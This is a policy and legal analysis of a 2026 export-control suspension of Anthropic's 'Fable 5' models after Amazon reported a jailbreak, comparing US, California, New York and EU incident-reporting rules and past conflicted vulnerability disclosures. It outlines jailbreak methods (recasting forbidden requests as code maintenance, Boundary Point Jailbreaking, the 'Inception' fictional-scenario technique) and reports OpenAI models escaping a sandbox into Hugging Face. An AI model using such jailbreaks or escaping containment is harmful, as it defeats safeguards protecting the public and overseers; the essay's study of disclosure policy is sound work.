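The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's view that the cautious response to a suspected leak is to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". Officials can reverse a suspension but not an attacker's acquisition of knowledge. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal reasoning but accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

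This argument supports a suspension of a few days better than one of 19 days. As a suspension continues, officials have more time to test the finding, so uncertainty about it becomes a weaker reason to keep the suspension in place.

No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review, which would make a future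 challenge harder. A challenger could still argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### The June executive order

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed a much gentler executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary participation from industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, verify those found, and help distribute patches.

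The Treasury's role is another reason it made sense for Andy Jassy to call Scott Bessent, although the clearinghouse was not due until early July. It is less clear that Amazon's finding would have belonged there. The clearinghouse can help when a model discovers a hole in a hospital's software, and the hospital and the software's maker need to know. But a phrase that gets a model to look for holes is a flaw in the model's safeguards, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks.

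The same order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

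The order also states that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that the Fable directive was the preclearance regime the order had disclaimed, with even less process. This is a fair criticism of policy but a weaker legal argument, because the disclaimer only limits what that section authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce relied on export law.

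### What developers have promised US officials

When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic promised the government that it would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify the appropriate officials. It would let the government independently test any new safeguards it built in response, and would take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised the government earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside government testers. It also promised computing power for government research.

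These commitments would make officials less dependent on a partner such as Amazon for news of a safeguard failure. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it set no specific deadline for notifying anyone. Because Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, the commitments would not have required it to tell the government even if they had been in place in early June.

Officials have also limited a release by request. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer announced it was limiting its new models, at the government's request, to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The developer called this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but the description matches OpenAI and GPT-5.6. A request has no legal force, but this one came two weeks after Commerce forced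 a competitor's models offline, so the developer had good reason to agree.

A broader set of voluntary commitments followed on 29 September, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so some companies may choose their auditors before those standards exist.

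Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the six, although both host other developers' models. The auditors could become an important new group of finders. Like the testers whom developers invite today, they may learn of failures that are not public, and their work will be more valuable if their contracts let them tell officials.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines four kinds:

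- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

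A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

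Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

An unused jailbreak will almost never meet this definition. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without actual harm, and it concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user usually deceives the model.

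Even serious events can fall outside the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state when its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The main reason is that nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. KQED partly attributes the lack of a reporting duty to an exclusion for safety tests, but that exclusion applies only to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability.

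California's SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic's draft severity scale in one respect. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak gets a low score for capability gain if other public models can already do the same thing. SB 53 excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if people can get it, in much the same form, from a source such as a textbook that isn't a foundation model (the broad class of AI model that includes Claude and GPT). A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a competitor's model provides the same information.

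Members of the public, including business partners and competitors, may also report a critical safety incident. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from Cal OES, California's emergency services office, links to a confidential portal for these reports. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. State public-records law does not require it to release them.

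In California, an outsider's finding that a safeguard doesn't work as the developer claims might give the attorney general evidence that the developer violated SB 53, even without a reportable incident. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

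New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It defines incidents as California does but shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The public may report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

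The New York law could also have helped officials judge a finder's interests. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the act, requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5%, while a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%. Anthropic went public in November, six weeks before the law takes effect, so it won't have to name Amazon or Google.

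### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. As in California, a jailbreak that nobody has used does not normally qualify.

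The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign it must report the most serious disruption of infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health or property. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the duty applies when someone reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, so companies cannot wait for proof. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the EU AI Act's own reporting duty still applies to it.

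These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, an explicit power to do what Commerce did with export law. The developer has procedural rights when the Commission uses this power.

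Article 89 of the act lets companies that build products on someone else's model ("downstream providers") complain that the developer has broken its obligations, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) went online on 31 July. The complainant must give its name, explain why it qualifies and provide enough information for officials to assess the alleged violation.

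Amazon might qualify because it builds Alexa+ partly on Claude, provided it offers that product in the EU. A cloud company that only resells access to a model has a weaker claim. Either company would also have to allege a breach of the act. A jailbreak is not automatically a breach, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The complaint would be stronger if the developer had ignored earlier warnings or tested its safeguards badly.

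Many companies may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the accused company can see the case file while defending itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it. The article also describes a separate tool that lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A researcher at a cloud partner could probably use it even if the partner did not want to complain.

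Findings can also reach the AI Office independently, through the act's scientific panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90* of the act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the board of member states' representatives, the AI Office can use its powers to investigate.

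An outside researcher cannot issue an alert but could bring a finding to the panel's attention. This is appealing when the finding comes from an investor or competitor, because experts would consider the evidence before the Commission acted on it. However, their review may take more than a day, and an alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

### Can a contract stop a finder from telling officials?

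The contract terms that covered Amazon's tests are not public, so it is unclear whether Amazon needed Anthropic's permission to speak to officials. Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but no known law required Amazon to report the jailbreak.

A US court might refuse to enforce a promise of silence if the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighed the reasons for keeping the promise. The finder would have a better case if the danger was serious and it told only officials who could act on the information, and no more than they needed to know. It might not have broken its promise if it found the jailbreak through ordinary public access. But a finder has to decide whether to disclose before it knows how a court would rule, and a small testing company may not be able to afford to lose a lawsuit.

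Individual employees have clearer protection than companies. SB 53 prohibits developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

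An employee can therefore have legal protection for reporting a jailbreak that the developer has no duty to report. The protection does not cover cloud partners or testing companies as businesses. It probably does not cover their staff either when they report a problem in another company's model, since the law mainly covers developers and their own employees.

Federal protections also depend on a suspected violation of law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals who confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official solely to report or investigate such a violation, but a jailbreak is often dangerous without being evidence of one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from reporting a possible breach of securities law to it. The SEC rule now matters more at Anthropic, because misleading shareholders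 about its safeguards could be such a breach. A company cannot be a whistleblower under the SEC's rules.

The EU's whistleblower directive goes further, protecting people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and shareholders. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects companies connected with the whistleblower from retaliation. If a researcher at a small testing firm reported a developer, the directive could limit the developer's ability to cancel the firm's contract in retaliation.

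### The right to petition, even against a competitor

US law gives companies wide freedom to ask the government to act against a rival. *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) concerned a publicity campaign that railroads ran to get laws passed and enforced against trucking companies. Relying partly on the First Amendment right to petition the government, the Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate antitrust law, even if the railroads' only aim was to destroy the truckers as competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to companies that approach executive officials together.

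So Amazon could ask the White House to restrict Fable 5 without breaking antitrust law, whatever it hoped to gain. The five or more other companies that reportedly called officials would also be protected, even if they had coordinated their calls.

The protection does not cover a "sham", which the Court defined in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) as a lawsuit that no reasonable litigant could expect to win and that is brought to hurt a competitor through the process itself. By analogy, a company that made up a jailbreak to tie up a rival in investigations could lose its protection. Amazon's report is unlikely to fit that description, because Anthropic agreed that the technique got past a safeguard, though it disputed how serious the finding was.

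In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the right to petition gave no absolute immunity to a man sued for libel over letters he had written to President Reagan. A finder who knowingly made false claims to a government about a competitor's model could face a similar suit. The antitrust rule protecting petitions also does not necessarily excuse a breach of contract, so a partner that is also a competitor may be free to petition but still owe damages for breaking a promise of confidentiality.

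### One jailbreak under three sets of rules

Suppose a cloud partner discovers a universal jailbreak of a frontier model that it hosts and uses in its own products. The jailbroken model will guide a user through a complete attack on an electricity company. Nobody has used the jailbreak yet. The partner tells the developer, which thinks the finding is minor.

Now suppose criminals find the same jailbreak, direct the model through a real attack and black out a region for a day. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to $200 million. The table shows how each place's rules would apply if the blackout happened there.

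| Rules | Before anyone uses the jailbreak | After the blackout | What officials could do to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Nobody has a general duty to report. The partner may tell officials, subject to its contract. | The developer still has no general duty to report. | Ask the developer to limit access, or try another export-control letter |
| California | Nobody has to report. The partner may use the portal, but the jailbreak is not an incident as defined. | The developer probably doesn't have to report. | Seek penalties if the developer broke SB 53, but not suspend the model under that law |
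| EU | The developer has no incident to report. The partner may complain if it can show a breach of the act, and the scientific panel may issue an alert. | The developer must report, within 2 or 15 days if it signed the code. | Investigate, require changes, fine the developer, or restrict or recall the model |

The EU deadline is two days if officials classify the blackout as a serious and irreversible disruption. A company could argue that a one-day blackout was reversible, in which case the 15-day deadline for serious property damage would probably apply.

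Under California's rules, the developer probably doesn't have to tell state officials about its model's part in the attack, because the damage is well below $1 billion. Even a $2 billion blackout might not count, because the law covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, and here the criminals were directing the model.

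## What happened in other industries when the finder had a stake?

Other companies with money at stake had reported dangerous flaws in somebody else's product before Amazon did. Their reports and others led to a recall of heart pacemakers, a rush to repair computer chips and a public quarrel between Google and Microsoft. US law requires shops to report dangerous goods that they profit from selling. Most of the findings in these cases were true, including those from people who hoped to gain from a fall in the maker's share price. The arguments were mainly about how serious the flaws were and whom the finder should have told.

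### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude's pacemakers

MedSec, a start-up that tests the security of medical devices, spent 18 months on research without earning any revenue. It examined pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from the main manufacturers and concluded that St. Jude Medical's were far less secure than the rest. It took its research to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. A short seller borrows and sells shares, then profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. MedSec's chief executive told Reuters, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News, that MedSec had proposed the bet against St. Jude.

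Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016. *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, describes two attacks that could work from about 50 feet away. One made an implanted device malfunction and the other drained its battery. The report disclosed Muddy Waters' bet against St. Jude Medical and said that MedSec's pay depended partly on investment profits. It left out technical details that could help an attacker. Muddy Waters sent a version to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and to the Department of Homeland Security.

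St. Jude got no private warning. Muddy Waters acknowledged that this broke with standard practice, but said neither firm was confident that St. Jude would put patients before profits.

St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day and closed 5% down. Muddy Waters would not disclose the size of its bet, so outsiders can't tell how much it made. St. Jude sued both firms for defamation, accusing them of a scheme to manipulate the market.

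The first outside review, by University of Michigan researchers, found that the report did not prove the flaws existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). That autumn a team working for Muddy Waters' lawyers reached the opposite conclusion. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a paid member of the team, writes in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that it reproduced MedSec's most serious claim in under three hours, using a laptop and cheap tools. But the team was installing software that MedSec had already written, so the short time is little evidence of how hard the attack was to develop.

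US officials largely settled that the flaws were real. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), first issued that January, credited MedSec with finding a flaw in the bedside unit that sends a patient's data to doctors. St. Jude had confirmed the flaw and written a fix. In August, after the healthcare company Abbott had bought St. Jude, a second advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), credited MedSec with finding three flaws in the pacemakers themselves.

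| What Muddy Waters claimed in 2016 | What officials later found |
|---|---|
| An attacker nearby could interfere with an implanted device or drain its battery | True of the pacemakers, according to CISA |
| Low-level hackers could exploit the main flaws | An attacker would need "high skill", according to both advisories |
| St. Jude would probably have to recall its devices and stop selling them for at least two years | Abbott recalled the pacemakers in August 2017, but only to update their software, and new ones came with the update installed |
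| St. Jude could not be trusted to act on a private warning | Nobody had tried, but the FDA found that St. Jude had mishandled an earlier one |

The last entry is based on a warning letter, FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017). St. Jude commissioned a security assessment, which it received in April 2014. It then rated its remaining risks as acceptable, although according to the assessment several were not adequately controlled. This doesn't prove that St. Jude would have ignored MedSec, but it makes MedSec's distrust look less like an excuse.

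The recall covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and the FDA notice reprinted by BioSpace mentions no known harm to patients. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, calls it the first FDA recall over a cybersecurity risk. Abbott settled with Muddy Waters by April 2018. During the negotiations, Muddy Waters complained publicly about confidentiality terms that Abbott had proposed. According to Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs*, Abbott replied that Muddy Waters had left out a sentence promising not to interfere with government inquiries.

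MedSec had a very clear conflict of interest, but it was right that the devices had dangerous flaws. MedSec and Muddy Waters were less reliable on how easy the flaws were to exploit and what would follow, which is where a short seller gains most from exaggeration. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it the opposite incentive, but the same distinction between whether a flaw exists and how serious it is applies usefully to jailbreaks. Someone with no stake can often check whether a technique works, and should be most sceptical of the finder's claims about how much harm it could do.

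The FDA also handled its uncertainty very differently from the Commerce Department, which acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak in about a day. The FDA told patients to keep using their devices while it investigated, and took four and a half months to confirm the first flaw. Even then, it judged that the bedside unit's health benefits outweighed the risks (Fortune, 2017). The comparison is a little unfair to Commerce, because someone who loses access to a chatbot can use another one, while a patient needs surgery to switch pacemakers.

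### CTS Labs and AMD

CTS Labs, a small Israeli security firm, told the chipmaker AMD on 12 March 2018 that it had found 13 vulnerabilities in AMD's processors and chipsets. Less than 24 hours later, it announced the findings publicly with a dedicated website and video interviews. The firm said in a disclaimer that it might have, "directly or indirectly, an economic interest" in the share prices of companies it wrote about.

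About an hour after the announcement, Viceroy Research, which had previously advocated short selling, published a 25-page report arguing that AMD's shares were worth nothing and that the company would go bankrupt. SearchSecurity's *Leaked report on AMD chip flaws raises ethical disclosure questions* cites a Reuters report that short selling of AMD spiked on the two previous trading days. CTS Labs denied that Viceroy was a client and said a third party must have leaked the research. AMD's shares nevertheless rose that day, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018). It is unclear whether CTS Labs made any money from the affair.

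The flaws were real. CTS Labs had paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check them, and the firm's *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirms that the demonstration code worked. Trail of Bits also wrote that most users faced no immediate risk and that it had advised CTS Labs to report through a coordinator. A reviewer paid by the finder can therefore still be useful, provided the reviewer is free to publish unflattering points like these.

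AMD replied eight days after the private report, and TechPowerUp reproduced the reply in *Initial AMD Technical Assessment of CTS Labs Research* (2018). AMD accepted the findings but pointed out that an attacker would first need administrator access to the computer, which already allows a great deal of damage. Anthropic defended Fable 5 similarly, saying that the technique added little to what an attacker could already do.

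In *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities*, CTS Labs then accused AMD of playing down the problem and predicted that many fixes would take months. According to Mott's *AMD Ships Vulnerability Patches To Ecosystem Partners*, AMD later told Tom's Hardware that within about 30 days it had sent its partners patches for all the flaws in its server chips, including a group of flaws that CTS Labs had thought would need new hardware. But the partners were still testing these patches, and patches for other products had yet to follow, so CTS Labs was partly right about the wait. No regulator oversees processors as the FDA oversees pacemakers, so customers had to weigh AMD's account against that of a firm that might profit from their alarm.

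CTS Labs' argument for its short notice deserves a better reception than it got. In *Response to the amdflaws publication*, the company's chief technology officer, Luk-Zilberman, objects that ordinary disclosure lets the maker decide whether to tell customers about a problem before there is a patch, and that makers almost never do. He would tell the maker and the public on the same day, describing the impact but publishing technical details only after there is a fix. He admits that people have little reason to believe such an announcement, and says CTS Labs should have used five outside reviewers instead of one.

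Seven years later Google's Project Zero adopted part of this idea with its early notices of reported flaws. The notices drew little of the same suspicion, probably because they list only the product and the dates, make no claims about the damage, and cover every maker the same way. CTS Labs made dramatic claims about one company and told readers only that it "may" have a financial interest. Such a vague disclaimer gives readers a reason for doubt but not the facts to resolve it, such as whether the firm had placed a bet and how large it was.

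It is also harder to write an early warning without giving away the method for a jailbreak than for a chip flaw. An attacker learns very little from "AMD's security processor has a flaw." The technique in Amazon's report was mostly to present a forbidden request as routine code maintenance, and anyone who reads that description knows roughly what to try. A finder could safely announce the model, the date and the kind of harm, but often could not safely outline how the jailbreak works.

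### Google's Project Zero and Microsoft

Google has an obvious interest in the flaws that Project Zero finds. The comments on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) include the complaint that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when a finding reduces confidence in a competitor's product. They also include the usual answer, that half the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products.

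Google and Microsoft clashed publicly in January 2015. Google's Project Zero had privately told Microsoft about a Windows flaw the previous October, and its deadline expired two days before Microsoft's monthly release of patches. Microsoft asked Google to wait the two days, but Google published anyway. Microsoft (2015) conceded that Google had kept to its announced timeline, but wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Microsoft was not neutral either. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) argues that Microsoft had forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry a decade earlier, when it was the dominant company.

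The flaw was real and Microsoft was about to patch it, so the two companies disagreed only about timing. Microsoft's objection was reasonable, since waiting two more days would not have hurt Google and would have spared Windows users some risk. But if the Google team had granted extensions whenever they seemed sensible, it would have had to decide, case by case, which competitors deserved one. Project Zero instead changed its rule in February 2015 to allow extra time for any maker that committed to releasing a patch within 14 days of the deadline.

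Google Project Zero (2019), a page last updated in July 2025, counts 1,927 flaws reported since that change. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Over its whole history, it had made exceptions for only 10 of 2,103 flaws. These are Google's own figures, but they are easier to check than a motive because the reports eventually become public.

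Two other rules limit what Google can gain. Normally only the team and a few engineers working with it can read a report before publication, and Google's product teams get no head start on flaws in other companies' software that Google uses. When the flaw is in a Google product, Project Zero reports it through the same channel an outsider would use. Google still has a commercial interest in the findings, but these rules give it few chances to act on that interest. A competitor can predict what Project Zero will do with a finding without knowing what anyone at Google wants. Amazon had published no such rule for jailbreaks, so in early June 2026 nobody could have predicted what it would do with a jailbreak of Claude.

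If a maker says it won't patch a reported issue, Project Zero publishes the technical details and its own view of the maker's response. It reasons that a maker who doesn't consider something a security flaw can't object to people discussing it. Project Zero says makers assess its reports more carefully as a result.

This rule would work badly for jailbreaks. It would have let Amazon publish its technique as soon as Anthropic called it minor. But if Amazon believed the technique was dangerous, publishing would have caused the harm it was worried about. Project Zero can use the rule because it seldom disagrees with a maker about severity, which was the main dispute between Amazon and Anthropic.

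### Amazon and US consumer-product law

A retailer that discovers a fire risk in a heater it sells has a good reason to say nothing, because a recall would cost it sales and annoy its supplier. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report such risks anyway. They must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A company that is unsure may first investigate for up to ten working days. A company that knowingly fails to report can face civil penalties of up to about $17 million for a related series of violations.

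The law doesn't require a company to be certain before it reports, and reporting is not an admission that the product is defective. The Commission generally keeps the report confidential until it has agreed on a remedy or begun legal action. A distributor or retailer can meet its initial duty by writing to the manufacturer and sending the Commission a copy, so both learn of the problem at the same time.

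Amazon spent years arguing that it was a logistics provider, more like a delivery company than a shop, and not a distributor of the goods that other companies sold through its website. The case began in July 2021 and concerned more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hairdryers without protection against electric shock, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Outside sellers owned the goods, and Amazon stored and shipped them for a fee. Amazon had removed the items from sale, warned buyers and given refunds as account credit.

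In July 2024 the Commission unanimously ruled that Amazon was a distributor of these goods and was legally responsible for their recall. It found Amazon's messages to buyers inadequate, and in January 2025 it ordered the company to send new notices and give refunds to buyers who proved they had destroyed or disposed of the items. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order. The dispute was much more about Amazon's legal role than about whether the goods were dangerous.

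The ruling was about recalls, but the reporting duty also covers distributors. If Amazon learns that a detector it ships for another seller doesn't work, it has to report this, so its decision to report is almost no evidence that it hopes to promote its own detectors. A company can still word its report to make a rival look bad. If it doesn't report at all, observers have reason to ask why.

Amazon, as a reseller of Claude, similarly sits between the maker and the customer, but no similar US duty to report covered Fable 5. Amazon had to choose whether to speak, and commentators spent weeks guessing at its reasons. A duty to report would have explained why Amazon spoke, but not whether the government's response was proportionate.

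The comparison is weaker on the question of what to report. Few hairdryers electrocute people, so a dangerous one stands out, and the Commission can buy the same model and test it. But every frontier model has jailbreaks. A cloud partner that had to report each one within 24 hours would send officials many findings, most of them trivial, and the officials would still have to work out which ones mattered.

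### Flaws without a complete fix

St. Jude updated its software, AMD issued patches, Microsoft repaired Windows, and a buyer can throw away a faulty detector. In each case the remedy gave the dispute a natural end. Finders could tell from it when publishing details had become reasonably safe, and outsiders could test it. For instance, before the pacemaker update went out, an independent security firm verified that it addressed the flaws MedSec had found.

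Developers can often fix a jailbreak only partially. A developer could then call it fixed and the finder could disagree, both in good faith, and a rule that starts a 30-day countdown "from the fix" would not resolve the dispute.

Publishing an unfixed jailbreak may also be more dangerous than publishing an unfixed software flaw. Project Zero argues that publishing a flaw after a vendor misses the deadline barely helps attackers, because a report usually covers one step of an attack and the rest takes skilled work. Someone who reads a working jailbreak prompt may only need to copy it. Project Zero has made exceptions when attackers would have had little work left to do. In 2023 it withheld four flaws in Samsung's modem chips past the deadline because it thought skilled attackers could quickly work out how to use them to take over phones remotely.

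The pacemaker case is the best guide to living with a partial remedy, because the update had its own risks. RAPS reports that the update could erase a device's settings or stop it working, though at rates well below 1%. The official advice was for doctors and patients to decide together whether to install it, and some could reasonably decline. Making a classifier stricter involves a similar trade-off, but a developer usually sets one level of strictness for millions of users, whereas a doctor can weigh the risks for each patient. The people an attacker might harm also have no say in the developer's decision.

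## What rules would make a report from a conflicted finder trustworthy?

Most published plans for handling jailbreaks focus on how serious a finding is, and few address what the finder stands to gain from it. A good severity check partly makes up for this. If a neutral laboratory can establish within a day that a technique adds nothing to an attacker's tools, the finder's motive hardly matters. But governments may act before anyone has finished checking. Conflict-of-interest rules are most useful during that period, because governments have to rely on the finder.

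### The CNAS plan

CNAS published its plan on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

The balance between attack and defence can change quickly. In January, Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts on its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Attackers normally can't tell from a refusal how close a prompt came to working. The institute's method randomly distorts a batch of harmful prompts so that some get through, and uses the proportion that do as a score. The attacker then improves the attack text while gradually removing the distortions, until the undistorted prompts work too. Officials who had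 followed this research would have been less surprised when somebody jailbroke Fable 5 within days.

The two agencies would also run a standing process for new reports:

1. They take in the report.
2. They reproduce the attack and try variants of it.
3. They test it on other developers' models.
4. They assess its severity.
5. They share the results across the government and decide what the public can safely learn.

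The government would then match its response to the risk. The mildest option is to have the developer patch the jailbreak. Stronger options are to correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with verified identities, or end public access entirely. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their own systems.

Reproducing the finding and testing other models would make officials less dependent on the finder's word. But the CNAS process has no step for asking about the finder's interests and sets no deadlines. It also does not require officials to wait for the results, since it "would not make decisions for the government".

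The two agencies are not clearly neutral either. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, and the NSA reportedly pressed for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### A clearinghouse and narrower NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent clearinghouse handle reports. It would accept them all year from people whose identities it had checked, and grade each report against one rubric with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a short embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, and would pay the finder a bounty from developers' contributions. It would also publish figures on how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long the fixes take.

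This plan mainly addresses the conflict of interest of the developer, which has an interest in playing down its own failures. As long as developers do the grading, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include these overrulings.

These rules would also narrow the NDAs in testing programmes. Prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the weakness was fixed or a set period had passed. Finders could also notify governments, and any other developer whose models had the same weakness.

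The exception for governments would help a small testing firm that now risks a lawsuit for warning an official. A cloud partner with a rival model could also use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attach no conditions to it. A sensible condition would require the finder to send the developer the same document it gives the government, on the same day, much as US retailers can report a dangerous product by writing to the manufacturer and sending the regulator a copy. The finder could skip this step if it had good reason to think the developer would destroy evidence.

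The clearinghouse would also have conflicts, because developers would pay for its bounties and help write its rubric. Amazon could be a contributor, a finder and a part-owner of the developer under review, all in the same case. Experts with no ties are scarce too. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI and governments, and Gleave sits on METR's board and the EU's scientific panel. The essay discloses these ties.

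A neutral coordinator can already publish one warning that covers several competitors. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned the public about techniques that worked on several companies' services. In one of them, called Inception, a user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then adapts it into another in which the model has no safeguards. Grading a disputed jailbreak of a single model is harder, because it may require access that only the developer can give.

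### What developers and evaluators propose

Anthropic plans to respond faster to more severe jailbreaks. For the worst, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences immediately "upon confirmation of severity". But if Anthropic itself confirms the severity, it can underrate a finding, and the promise would never take effect. Monitoring reports around the clock means someone reads them sooner, but it does not change who judges them.

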